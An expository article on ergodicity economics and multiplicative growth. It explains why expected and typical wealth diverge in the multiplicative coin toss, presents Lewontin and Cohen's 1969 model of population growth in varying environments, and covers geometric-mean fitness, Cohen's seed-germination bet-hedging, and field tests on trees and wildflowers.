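# Ergodicity economics and expected value when gains and losses compound

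## Averaging over many players and averaging over time

Ergodicity economics is a research programme about decisions whose results build on one another over time, such as repeated investments. It starts from the mathematical fact that when gains and losses multiply a person's wealth instead of adding to it, the average wealth of a large group can keep growing while almost every member loses nearly everything. Biologists found the same effect in populations that live through good and bad years, and gamblers found it when they asked how much to bet. The physicist Ole Peters, who has led the programme since 2011, argues that economists have used the group average in problems that depend on what happens to one person over time. Many economists reject that criticism, though they accept the arithmetic.

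### The two averages

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the amount a gambler holds after tossing a coin. Its expected value is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expectation* (2010) gives the example of a student drawn at random from a class, whose expected exam score is the class average.

If many people independently play the same gamble once each, the mean of their results approaches the gamble's expected value as the number of players grows. Physicists therefore also call the expected value the ensemble average, an ensemble being an imagined collection of parallel copies of one system. An individual player may never receive this amount. For example, a fair coin toss that pays $50 on heads and costs $40 on tails has an expected value of $5, although no single toss yields $5.

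To estimate a time average, an observer follows one player for many rounds and takes the mean of some quantity recorded in each round. The time average is the value that this mean approaches as the number of rounds grows. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, calls a quantity ergodic if its time average equals its expected value. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, state the condition more fully. The expected value must stay constant over time, and the average along one history must converge to it with probability one. Convergence with probability one allows exceptions, such as an endless run of heads, as long as their combined probability is zero.

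Whether the two averages agree depends on how wealth changes from one round to the next. Under additive dynamics, each round adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on current wealth. Under multiplicative dynamics, each round multiplies current wealth by a random factor. Earnings from work are roughly additive, and returns on investments are multiplicative. Peters and Gell-Mann compare a millionaire with someone who has almost nothing. In an additive model, both have the same chance of gaining $10,000, while in a multiplicative model, both have the same chance of gaining 1% of their wealth.

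### A coin that multiplies wealth

The programme's standard example is a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The player's whole wealth is exposed to the coin in every round. The expected factor for one round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

Because the tosses are independent, expected wealth grows by 5% each round, and after T rounds it is 1.05^T times the starting amount.

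Over a long run, a single player who keeps playing gets heads on about half of the tosses and tails on the other half. A head and a tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so each such pair of rounds loses the player 10%. The factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, which is a loss of about 5%. Peters points out in *The infamous coin toss* that a head and a tail in succession for one player are not equivalent to a head for one player and a tail for another. If two players start with a dollar each, the one who gets heads gains 50 cents and the one who gets tails loses 40, so together they gain 10 cents, while a single player who starts with a dollar and gets both loses 10 cents.

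Two rounds are enough to show the split. Four sequences are possible, each with a probability of one quarter:

| Tosses | Wealth after two rounds, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2.25 |
| Heads, tails | 0.90 |
| Tails, heads | 0.90 |
| Tails, tails | 0.36 |

The mean of the four results is 1.1025, which equals the expected value, 1.05 squared. Three of the four players have lost money, but the winner's gain of 1.25 exceeds their combined loss of 0.84.

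The gap widens quickly with more rounds. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, but the median player, with 50 heads and 50 tails, has 0.9^50 of the starting amount, or about half a cent for every dollar. Swapping one tail for a head multiplies final wealth by 1.5/0.6 = 2.5. Even so, a player with 55 heads finishes with only about half of the original stake, while one with 56 heads finishes about 26% ahead. The probability of getting at least 56 heads, and so finishing ahead, is about 14%.

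| Rounds | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Heads needed to profit | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 6 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 56 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 558 | 0.014% |

In *Ergodicity economics*, the economist Jason Collins simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100 and played 100 rounds. Their mean wealth at the end was $16,697, but their median wealth was 52 cents, and about 86% of them finished below $100. The richest player finished with $117,183,281, the amount that 71 heads in 100 tosses would produce. This was about 70% of the group's money, and without that player the mean would have been about $5,000.

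The expected value depends on rare players like that one. More than half of the expected wealth after 100 rounds comes from histories with 71 or more heads, which occur about once in 62,000 attempts. A group's mean is a reliable guide to the expected value only if the group is large enough to contain some of these histories, and the size needed grows with the number of rounds. When Collins ran the same 10,000 players on to 1,000 rounds, their mean wealth fell to $24, although the expected value by then was more than 10²³ dollars. So the order of the two steps matters. A sufficiently large group will have a mean close to the expected value after a fixed number of rounds, but if the group's size is fixed and play goes on long enough, every member's wealth heads towards zero, and so does the group's mean.

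The same pattern holds for other coins. If each factor is x₁ with probability p and x₂ with probability q, the product of N factors has an expected value of (px₁ + qx₂)^N and a most probable value of (x₁^p × x₂^q)^N. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page that draws on a 1990 tutorial by the physicist Sidney Redner, explains that the average of a sum of random variables is a good approximation to its most probable value. This is usually not true of products, because rare events in the tail of the distribution dominate the average.

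A player who can choose the size of the bet can turn the long-run loss into growth by betting a smaller share of their wealth. The Kelly fraction is the share that makes this growth fastest.

### A coin that adds and subtracts fixed sums

Suppose instead that heads adds $50 and tails subtracts $40 in every round, however much the player has, and that players can go into debt. The expected change is a gain of $5 per round. A single player who throws heads half of the time gains $50 as often as they lose $40, so their average over time is also a gain of $5 per round.

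With the additive coin, a player who starts with $100 has an expected wealth of $600 after 100 rounds, and the median is also $600. A player needs at least 45 heads to come out ahead, and about 86% of players get them. The multiplicative coin offers the same amounts on the first toss from $100, but about 86% of players lose money over 100 rounds. Peters and Gell-Mann plotted both versions using the same sequence of heads and tails. Wealth in the additive version rose along with its expected value, while wealth in the multiplicative version shrank even though its expected value rose.

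Under additive dynamics, the change in wealth from one round to the next is ergodic, but wealth itself is not. The expected value of wealth rises by $5 every round, so there is no constant to which an average could converge. Peters gives a simpler example in *Reproducibility and weak ergodicity breaking*, a coin that scores plus one for heads and minus one for tails. The average of the individual scores settles at zero, their expected value. The running total is a random walk, and its time average never settles, even though its expected value is also zero. Whether "the coin" is ergodic therefore depends on which quantity is meant.

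### Geometric means and logarithms

The two results for the multiplicative coin correspond to the arithmetic and geometric means of its factors. The arithmetic mean of n numbers is their sum divided by n, and the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. For 1.5 and 0.6, the arithmetic mean is 1.05 and the geometric mean is about 0.949. Compounding depends on the geometric mean, because multiplying wealth by it in every round would give the same final wealth as the actual factors. The geometric mean of positive numbers is smaller than the arithmetic mean unless all the numbers are equal.

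Logarithms help because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the factors in successive rounds are r₁, r₂ and so on, wealth after T rounds is

W(T) = W(0) × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T,

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln W(T) = ln W(0) + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_T.

The logarithm of wealth thus follows additive dynamics. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from one distribution converges to their expected value, so one player's average change in log wealth per toss converges to ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053. This is the coin's time-average growth rate. Its exponential is 0.949, the geometric mean again. So under multiplicative dynamics the ergodic quantity is the change in the logarithm of wealth, and its expected value does describe what happens to one player in the long run.

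A player who took the arithmetic mean of the factors from each round would get 1.05, the same as the expected value. The factors themselves are ergodic, but wealth does not grow at the rate of their arithmetic mean. The economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, concludes that the gap between the two curves has "nothing to do with ergodicity". He attributes it to Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the expected logarithm of a random variable is never greater than the logarithm of its expected value. Peters does not contest the theorem, and his 2019 article traces the inequality between the two means back to Euclid. He describes his own contribution as framing the matter as a question about ergodicity, and the two disagree about whether that framing adds anything.

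Peters uses the word "ergodic" more loosely than mathematicians do. In mathematics, a system is ergodic if its overall probabilities stay fixed as it evolves and it does not divide into separate parts that a history can never leave. Peters gives a counterexample in which a coin is tossed once and the result is recorded forever after. Every history then stays at plus one or minus one, so none has an average near the expected value of zero. The strict definition does not apply to wealth under the multiplicative coin at all, because the probability distribution of wealth changes from round to round and never settles. In ergodicity economics, the term applies to a particular quantity and requires only that its average over many players match its average over time.

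### Expected utility

Economists usually model choice under uncertainty with expected utility theory, in which a consistent chooser acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each level of wealth. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis in 1944. Applied work most often uses the isoelastic family of utility functions, u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), where x is wealth and the parameter η (eta) measures aversion to risk. At η = 0 utility is linear and the chooser cares only about expected wealth. As η approaches 1 the formula becomes ln x, and larger values mean greater caution. A person with $100 and logarithmic utility refuses the multiplicative coin, since the expected utility is 4.55 from playing and 4.61 from keeping the money. A person with η below about 0.49 accepts it. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics'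 is Pseudoscience*, treats logarithmic utility as one case among many, whereas Peters derives the logarithm from the dynamics of wealth. Much of the dispute over whether expected utility theory needs replacing rests on that difference.

### Who developed the subject

*Ergodicity economics*, Peters's history of the field, begins with the letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654, from which the idea of expected value emerged. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a lottery with an infinite expected value that nobody would pay much to play, and in 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered with an early form of expected utility. The question of when an expected value equals a time average came from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann and others raised it in the 1870s in their work on gases.

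In 1870 the English mathematician William Allen Whitworth showed that, because of compounding, a gambler who repeatedly wins or loses 10% of the current wager on a fair coin loses about 0.5% per round. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, built a betting rule on long-run growth in 1956, and the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen published their model of populations in varying environments in 1969. None of them used the word "ergodicity" for their findings, as far as the ergodicity economics programme's own history of gambling and economics shows, and they mostly worked separately.

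 Kelly, for one, never mentioned ergodicity.

Peters trained in statistical physics and, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*, began applying its ideas to economics around 2006. He presented the multiplicative coin in a public lecture in 2011 and published papers that year on borrowing to invest and on Bernoulli's lottery. In *Time for a Change*, Peters (2012) told an audience at Gresham College in London, "Little of the mathematics I have presented is new." He was reinterpreting older results. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and the mathematician Alexander Adamou became his main collaborators, and the group at the London Mathematical Laboratory chose the name "ergodicity economics". Peters's 2019 article in *Nature Physics* brought the programme to a wide readership, and in June 2025 he and Adamou published its first textbook, which opens with the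 coin.

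## Lewontin and Cohen's 1969 model of a population in a varying environment

Populations of animals and plants also grow by multiplication. If every insect in a colony leaves two surviving offspring and then dies, a colony of 100 becomes 200 and one of 1,000 becomes 2,000. The number of surviving offspring varies from one generation to the next with rain, temperature and food. In *On population growth in a randomly varying environment* (1969), the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin and the theoretical ecologist Dan Cohen proved that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. A forecast that averages the rates of increase over good and bad generations can therefore predict growth for a population that is almost certain to die out.

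### What the model assumes

The model tracks a single number, the population size N. In each generation the environment sets a rate of increase, λ (lambda), which is the number of individuals in the next generation for each one alive now. After t generations the size is

N(t) = N(0) × λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ_t.

Each generation's λ is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, and λ does not depend on population size. A population that would double in a good year at 50 individuals would also double at 50 million, because the model leaves out all density dependence, including the effects of crowding and food shortages.

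The model describes the growth of a population of identical individuals, not changes in gene frequencies. Studying natural selection requires at least two types that respond differently to the same conditions, as in Cohen's 1966 model of desert seeds.

### Deriving the two growth rates

Let A be the arithmetic mean of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. For independent random variables, the expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values, so

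expected N(t) = N(0) × A^t.

The expected size therefore grows exactly as if the rate were A in every generation, no matter how much the rate varies.

Taking logarithms gives the size of a typical population, as it did for the coin. Each generation adds an independent random term, ln λ, to the logarithm of population size. Let G be the geometric mean of the rates, so that the average term is ln G, and let s² be the variance of one term. After t generations, the log size has mean ln N(0) + t ln G and variance t s². By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such terms approaches a normal distribution, so Lewontin and Cohen treated the logarithm of population size as normal. This is exact only if ln λ is itself normal, but otherwise the approximation improves as the generations pass.

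A normal distribution has half of its probability on each side of its mean. Half of all populations therefore end with a log size below about ln N(0) + t ln G, and the median population is about

N(0) × G^t.

*Stochasticity*, a chapter of a University of Oslo course text, calls ln G the stochastic growth rate, which is the same quantity as the time-average growth rate in ergodicity economics. As with the coin's two means, A can be above 1 while G is below 1. The expected population size then rises while the typical size falls.

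The same normal curve gives the chance that a population has fallen below one individual by generation t. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, the chance is approximately

Φ( (−ln N(0) − t ln G) / (s√t) ).

When G is below 1, ln G is negative, so the centre of the curve moves down in proportion to t, while its width grows only with the square root of t. The centre therefore ends up many widths below any fixed level, and the probability of being below that level tends to one. When G is above 1, the centre moves up and the probability tends to zero.

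Lewontin and Cohen also gave an approximation for the effect of variation. If σ² is the variance of λ, then

ln G ≈ ln A − σ²/(2A²).

In the Oslo text's simulation, a population starts at 100 and grows at a mean rate of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 30 years the expected size is 432 and the approximation puts the median at about 377, so mild variation makes a modest difference. With the same mean rate and a standard deviation above about 0.33, the correction for variation outweighs the growth and the typical population declines.

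### Certain growth and near-certain extinction

Suppose that good and bad generations are equally likely, and that a population doubles in a good generation and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in a bad one. The arithmetic mean rate is 1.2, so expected size grows by 20% per generation. The geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 0.4, or about 0.894, so a typical population loses more than 10% per generation.

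| Generations | Expected size | Median size | Chance of being below one individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,192 | 328 | 1% |
| 50 | 9.1 million | 3.8 | 44% |
| 100 | 83 billion | 0.014 | 69% |
| 200 | 6.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 91% |

After 50 generations, only about one population in 300 is as large as the expected size. About 16% are larger than they were at the start.

The last column gives exact probabilities, calculated from the number of good and bad generations. A population is below one individual after 50 generations if at most 24 of them were good, which has a 44% probability. The normal approximation gives 41% because it treats log size as continuous, although it changes in steps. By generation 200, both methods give 91%.

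The bell curve is much less reliable for the expected size. If log size after 50 generations were exactly normal with the same mean and variance, the expected size would be about 41 million instead of 9.1 million. The estimates differ because the expected size, as in the coin example, depends on the upper tail, and the central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution. The approximation for ln G also works poorly here because the variation is so large. It gives a typical loss of about 4% per generation, but the true loss is more than 10%.

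### Why extinction needs a threshold

No population in this model reaches zero, because multiplying a positive number by 2 or 0.4 always gives a positive number. Biologically, the median of 0.014 individuals after 100 generations can only mean that the population has died out. To model extinction, a modeller must therefore choose a size below which a population counts as extinct. One individual is the natural choice for an organism that can reproduce alone, but a sexual species needs at least two.

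The choice of threshold affects the chance of being below it at any given date. Raising the threshold from one individual to ten increases that chance after 50 generations from 44% to 56%. The choice does not affect the limit, because a typical population that keeps shrinking by the same proportion eventually falls below any threshold.

A population in the model can also fall below the threshold of one individual and recover before generation 50. Eight bad generations in a row reduce 1,000 individuals to 0.66. Ten good generations would then bring the number back to 671, and the formula would count this population as a survivor, although a real one would have died out at the eighth generation. About 54% of populations fall below one individual at some point in the first 50 generations, which is a better estimate of extinction than the 44% that are below it at the end.

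Counting those populations as extinct hardly changes the expected size. Each had less than one individual when it crossed the threshold, and even with 20% expected growth in every later generation, together they would contribute less than 0.1% of the total at generation 50. With this extinction rule, the expected size therefore still grows without limit, and the probability of extinction still approaches one.

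The threshold stands in for the effects of chance on individuals, which the model omits. A population of three can die out even in a good year because none of the three happens to breed. Ecologists call this demographic stochasticity, and they call variation that affects the whole population at once environmental stochasticity. Individual luck averages out in a large population, but the effects of a drought on all its members do not. Because the model multiplies the whole population by a single rate, it ignores demographic stochasticity, so the figures above probably understate the danger to a population that has already become small.

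### Limits on growth and runs of bad years

A real population cannot grow from 1,000 to 83 billion if its habitat can feed only a few thousand. Richard Levins considered growth towards a limit in a companion paper of 1969, *The effect of random variations of different types on population growth*. He used the logistic equation, in which growth slows as the population approaches the number its habitat can support, and let chance act on different parts of the equation. A bad year may reduce how fast the organisms breed or how many of them the habitat can feed, and these two kinds of variation can have different effects.

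With a ceiling on population size, the expected size can no longer go to infinity, as it does in Lewontin and Cohen's original result, and extinction becomes more likely. Without a ceiling, a population whose geometric mean rate is above 1 may grow so large that it never again comes near the threshold. With a ceiling of 1,000 and the rates used above, any eight bad generations in a row will end the population, and such a run will come eventually. A population with a geometric mean rate above 1 will also die out eventually if enough bad generations in a row can take it from the ceiling to the threshold.

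The geometric mean of the growth rates at low density, where crowding doesn't limit growth, still determines how long the population is likely to last. If this mean is below 1, a larger habitat helps very little. With rates of 2.0 and 0.4, raising the population ceiling tenfold delays extinction by only about 20 generations on average. If the mean is above 1, the expected time to extinction rises as a power of the ceiling, so a large habitat can protect a population for a very long time.

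Lewontin and Cohen's other main simplification was to treat the environments of successive generations as independent, but droughts, for example, often last several years. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) shows that the geometric mean still gives the long-run growth rate when successive environments are correlated, provided the environment is ergodic in the strict mathematical sense and the probabilities of different conditions stay constant.

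Correlation between generations changes the expected population size. In the example, two good generations multiply the population by 4, two bad ones by 0.16, and one of each by 0.8. If the generations are independent, the expected factor over two generations is 1.44. If the second generation has a 75% chance of repeating the conditions of the first, the expected factor rises to 1.76, although good and bad generations are still equally common. If good and bad generations strictly alternate, every population shrinks by 20% every two generations, and so does the expected size. The gap between expected and typical growth therefore depends on the order of good and bad generations as well as their frequency. Long runs of similar generations also make population sizes vary more, which makes extinction more likely for populations that would otherwise tend to grow.

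Population growth can be correlated from year to year even when the weather is not. The Oslo text explains that a good breeding year leaves a large group of individuals of the same age, which affects the population's growth for many years. The simple model cannot represent this because it does not distinguish young from old. *Solving the stochastic dynamics of population growth* credits Shripad Tuljapurkar and Steven Orzack with extending the theory to age-structured populations in the early 1980s. The sizes of these populations also follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, and variation in birth and survival rates lowers their long-run growth as well.

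### A test on forest trees

The assumptions about independent rates can be tested with repeated counts of the same population. Cohen, Xu and Schuster (2013), in *Stochastic multiplicative population growth predicts and interprets Taylor's power law*, used records from Black Rock Forest in Cornwall, New York. The first author is Joel Cohen, not the Dan Cohen of the 1969 model. Foresters had counted the trees on six small plots 15 times between 1931 and 2009, usually about five years apart. Dividing each count's density by the previous one gave 14 growth factors for each plot, or 84 in all. Their mean was 0.953, a loss of nearly 5% per interval, and the total number of trees fell from 551 to 221.

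Most of the checks showed no conflict with the model. The average factor did not differ significantly between plots or between dates, and the factors on each plot showed no significant correlation from one interval to the next. With only 14 factors per plot, however, the tests could easily have missed moderate correlations. The model's assumption of constant spread among the six plots failed, since the plots differed much more at some dates than at others and three of the four statistical tests rejected it. Cohen and colleagues attributed this result to an isolated burst of variation in 1965 and judged the model close enough to be useful. They also warned that five-year intervals could hide correlations between single years, and they left the effects of density dependence to further research.

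Cohen and colleagues then used the model to explain Taylor's law, a pattern that ecologists have found in hundreds of species. The law states that the variance of population density across similar places is proportional to a power of the mean density. The model implies that separate populations with the same rates diverge, so the variance grows relative to the square of the mean. If the mean is rising, the variance rises faster than the square of the mean, and the exponent in Taylor's law is greater than 2. If the mean is falling, the variance falls more slowly than the square of the mean, and the exponent is less than 2.

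For the shrinking forest, the model predicted an exponent of about 1.65. A line fitted to the five most recent counts gave 2.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 4.17. Cohen and colleagues counted this as agreement because the interval includes the prediction. But the interval is wide enough to be compatible with growth as well as decline, and the best estimate was above 2, which in the model indicates growth. The model did better at predicting the variances themselves. After Cohen and colleagues corrected for the limited number of years, the model's predicted range contained the observed variance at all five counts.

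The forest records do not test the claim that extinction can be nearly certain while expected population size rises, because the arithmetic mean rate was below 1 and the expected number of trees was falling too. The two averages were also close. By Lewontin and Cohen's approximation, the geometric mean was about 0.945 per interval, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.953. Over the whole period, these rates give an expected density of 51% of the starting level and a typical density of about 46%. The records support the model as a description of year-to-year change in one forest, but only the mathematics supports the claim about extinction.

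### Peters and the 1969 paper

Lewontin and Cohen found the same separation between expected and typical growth that Peters later made the basis of ergodicity economics. The evidence suggests that he found it independently. In his history of the field, Peters lists people who came across the problem before him, including Francis Galton and Henry Watson, who studied extinction in 1875, and says he knew nothing of them when he started. Lewontin and Cohen are not on the list. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Peters started from gambling and statistical physics rather than population biology.

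The programme's papers mentioned biology before they mentioned the 1969 result. In *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, Peters and Klein (2012) named populations as one use of their continuous-time growth model and pointed to consequences for ecology and evolutionary biology, but their 13 references do not include Lewontin and Cohen. The 1969 paper was fairly well known among biologists, and the Hebrew University's record lists 524 citations.

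In *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015, revised 2018), a paper on why organisms cooperate, Peters and Adamou cite Lewontin and Cohen for the distinction between arithmetic and geometric mean growth rates, and say that the difference "is known by evolutionary biologists". They thus recognised the 1969 paper as a predecessor of ergodicity economics, but there is no sign that it was the source of the programme's ideas. Peters applied the same mathematics to people deciding which gambles to accept, whereas Lewontin and Cohen studied a population whose rates of increase nobody had chosen.

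## Which average natural selection favours

Lewontin and Cohen's 1969 model leaves out natural selection, which acts when a population contains types that pass their differences on to their offspring. Biologists measure a type's success by its fitness, the average number of surviving offspring per member. When fitness varies between generations, they need a rule for averaging it. If good and bad years affect all members of a type together, the type with the highest geometric mean fitness eventually predominates. If luck affects each member independently, it averages out within each generation of a large population, and the type with the highest arithmetic mean fitness spreads.

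### Two types in one environment

If two asexually reproducing types have fitness w₁ and w₂ in a given generation, the ratio of their numbers is multiplied by w₁/w₂, which adds ln w₁ − ln w₂ to the logarithm of the ratio. Over many independent generations, the average addition converges to ln G₁ − ln G₂, where G₁ and G₂ are the geometric means of their fitness. The type with the higher geometric mean therefore eventually outnumbers the other by any given factor. A food shortage that halves the offspring of both types leaves the ratio unchanged, so the result also holds when total population size is capped.

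Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares a type that leaves 2 and 3 offspring in alternate generations with one that leaves 1 and 4. Both average 2.5 offspring per generation. After six generations, a founder of the steadier type has 216 descendants, compared with 64 for a founder of the other type.

The geneticist Everett Dempster published the first correct analysis of selection in a fluctuating environment in 1955, according to Turelli and colleagues (2001). He showed that among organisms with a single copy of each gene, the genotype with the highest geometric mean fitness eventually replaces the others. Stearns looked for the origin of this idea and found that later biologists credited Dempster, Lewontin and Cohen, or others who wrote between them. Those early writers, he found, had treated the idea as too obvious to need a source, though Lewontin and Cohen did acknowledge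 a debt to economics. The earliest use he could find was in Daniel Bernoulli's paper of 1738, which values a risky venture by multiplying the possible fortunes together and taking a root.

The type with the higher geometric mean can take a long time to prevail. Stearns warns that a riskier type may stay ahead for hundreds or even thousands of generations if bad generations are rare. Suppose one type exactly replaces itself in every generation, while another leaves 1% more offspring in ordinary generations but loses 90% of its numbers in one generation out of 200, on average. The second type has the lower geometric mean, about 0.998. But it has a 61% chance of avoiding disaster for the first 100 generations, in which case it would have grown 2.7-fold relative to the first type.

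### When both averages matter

In organisms that carry two copies of each gene, selection can depend on both averages. Haldane and Jayakar (1963), in *Polymorphism due to selection of varying direction*, studied a gene with two variants, or alleles, in a large population that mates at random. One allele is dominant, so an organism shows the recessive trait only if both of its copies are recessive. They found that neither allele disappears if the fitness of these recessive organisms, relative to all the others, has an arithmetic mean above 1 and a geometric mean below 1. Equally likely relative fitnesses of 2 and 0.4, the rates in the earlier example of a shrinking population, meet both conditions.

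Which average matters depends on which allele is rare. When the dominant allele is rare, nearly every organism shows the recessive trait, so the dominant allele's frequency changes by a factor of about 1/w per generation. These factors compound, and the allele spreads if the geometric mean of w is below 1. When the recessive allele is rare, with frequency q, most of its copies are in organisms that do not show the trait, so 1/q falls by about w − 1 per generation. These changes add up, and the allele spreads if the arithmetic mean of w is above 1. If both conditions hold, each allele recovers when it becomes rare.

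Norman (1975), in *An Ergodic Theorem for Evolution in a Random Environment*, proved a related result without full dominance. Norman set fitness at 1 for organisms with one copy of each allele and let it vary for the two types with two copies of the same allele. If the expected logarithm of fitness is negative for both of these types, both alleles persist, and the probability distribution of their frequencies converges to the same distribution from any starting mix. The theorem is ergodic in this strict mathematical sense. Both alleles can persist even if one type has an arithmetic mean fitness above 1 and the other has a mean below 1, although the first type's allele would drive out the other if fitness were constant at those means.

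### Cohen's annual plant

Three years before his paper with Lewontin, Cohen asked in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966) what share of its seeds an annual plant should germinate each year. The number of new seeds that a germinating seed yields depends on the weather. A dormant seed yields none that year but may survive to germinate later. Cohen derived the share that gives the highest long-term growth rate for any set of yields, their probabilities and the survival rates of dormant seeds.

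Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. A germinated seed yields 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability 0.9. If a share g of the seeds germinates, the number of seeds changes by a factor of

10g + 0.9(1 − g) = 0.9 + 9.1g in a good year, and

0.9(1 − g) in a bad year.

The long-run growth rate is the expected logarithm of the factor,

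½ ln(0.9 + 9.1g) + ½ ln(0.9(1 − g)).

At its maximum, the gain in good years from germinating slightly more seeds equals the loss in bad years:

9.1/(0.9 + 9.1g) = 1/(1 − g),

which gives g = 8.2/18.2, or about 45%.

| Share germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 2.72 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 1.40 |
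| 45% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.57 |
| 80% | 8.18 | 0.18 | 4.18 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean rises with the share of seeds that germinate, reaching 5 when they all do. But a plant that germinates every seed loses its whole line in the first bad year, and the chance of ten years without a bad one is 1 in 1,024. At 90% germination, the line survives bad years but still shrinks in the long run. If two lines start at the same size and go through ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, the one that germinates 45% of its seeds ends up about 178 times as large as the one that germinates 80%.

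Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. It lowers the plant's average number of offspring, here by almost half, but also reduces the variation between generations. Stearns notes that Cohen himself compared it to investment.

If a good year has probability p and yields Y seeds, a bad year yields none, and a dormant seed survives with probability v, the best share is

g = (pY − v)/(Y − v),

provided that pY is greater than v. As Y grows, this share approaches p. Raising the good-year yield from 10 seeds to 1,000 raises the best share only from 45% to 50%, because no harvest, however large, makes up for having nothing left after a bad year.

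Variable yields alone do not make dormancy worthwhile. Some seeds should stay dormant only if the harmonic mean of the yields (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals) is below the survival rate of a dormant seed, here 0.9. With a good-year yield of 10, if a bad year yielded 0.5 seeds per germinated seed instead of none, the harmonic mean would be 0.95, and the plant would do best to germinate every seed. If a bad year yielded 0.4, the mean would be 0.77, and the plant would do better to keep some seeds dormant.

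### Separate risks and shared risks

Cohen's calculation assumes that all the seeds face the same weather. Suppose instead that the plant's descendants scatter their seeds evenly over many patches every year, and that each patch independently has a good or a bad year. About half of the patches are then good in any year, so the line as a whole grows by close to the arithmetic mean. Full germination becomes the best strategy and multiplies the line by 5 a year. With two patches, the best share of seeds to germinate is 71%, and with ten it is 99.9%.

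The population geneticist John Gillespie studied what each kind of variation costs. Let μ be a genotype's mean offspring number and σ² the variance. If the variance comes from differences between generations that affect every member alike, the effective fitness is about

μ − σ²/(2μ),

which is the usual approximation to the geometric mean. If it comes from differences between individuals within a generation, Gillespie's 1974 result puts the effective fitness at about

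μ − σ²/N,

where N is the population size, as Shpak explains in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*. In a population of 1,000 with a mean near 1, a variance of 0.2 costs about 0.1 offspring per individual if all members share the risk, but only 0.0002 if each member's luck is independent.

Population size can therefore decide which of two genotypes selection favours. If one has a mean of 1.01 and a within-generation variance of 2, and the other has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, then by Gillespie's formula selection favours the second in populations below 100 and the first in larger ones. A larger population does not reduce the effect of variance caused by the weather, because weather affects every individual of a given genotype in the same way (Shpak and Proulx, 2007).

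Most risks fall somewhere between these extremes, since a drought may kill many seedlings but spare those in damp hollows. Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, brought both kinds into one framework by separating the variance of individual success from the correlation between individuals. If n members of a genotype each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

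σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

In a large population the second term vanishes, leaving ρσ². The variance therefore lowers the genotype's long-run growth in proportion to the correlation, from no effect at zero, where only the arithmetic mean matters, to its full effect at one. Dormancy helps Cohen's plant by weakening the correlation among its seeds, because dormant seeds survive a drought that kills the seedlings.

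### Field evidence

Biologists have tested Cohen's theory mostly on annual plants. A seed bank, or store of dormant seeds in the soil, counts as bet-hedging if it lowers the arithmetic mean growth rate, reduces the variance and raises the long-run growth rate. Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns*, checked all three conditions in 20 populations of *Clarkia xantiana*, a wildflower of California's southern Sierra Nevada. They used 15 years of plant counts and three rounds of experiments on buried seeds to estimate each population's growth, then compared it with what it would have been if every seed had germinated at the first opportunity.

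The seed bank lowered both the arithmetic mean and the variance in all 20 populations, but it raised long-run growth in only 7. The number is that high partly because the comparison is severe, since a population without a seed bank dies out after a single year of complete failure. When Siegmund and colleagues compared the real plants with hypothetical ones that germinated 99% of their seeds, the seed bank helped only 4 populations. It tended not to help where the surveys had recorded no complete failures. However, fifteen years may be too short to include a rare disastrous year, and one such year can change a geometric mean considerably.

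The theory did no better at predicting how many seeds germinate. In the model, the best share was below 100% in 13 populations, so some dormancy was favoured there. But observed shares were only about 10% to 30%, and the predicted ones were often two to five times as high. Populations with higher predicted shares did not have higher observed ones, and germination was not clearly related to seed survival or to the variability of reproduction. Siegmund and colleagues doubt that missed seedlings could explain so large a gap, and conclude that bet-hedging alone does not explain the plants' behaviour. Their model leaves out crowding, which could also favour delayed germination because a seed that germinates alongside many others may face more competition.

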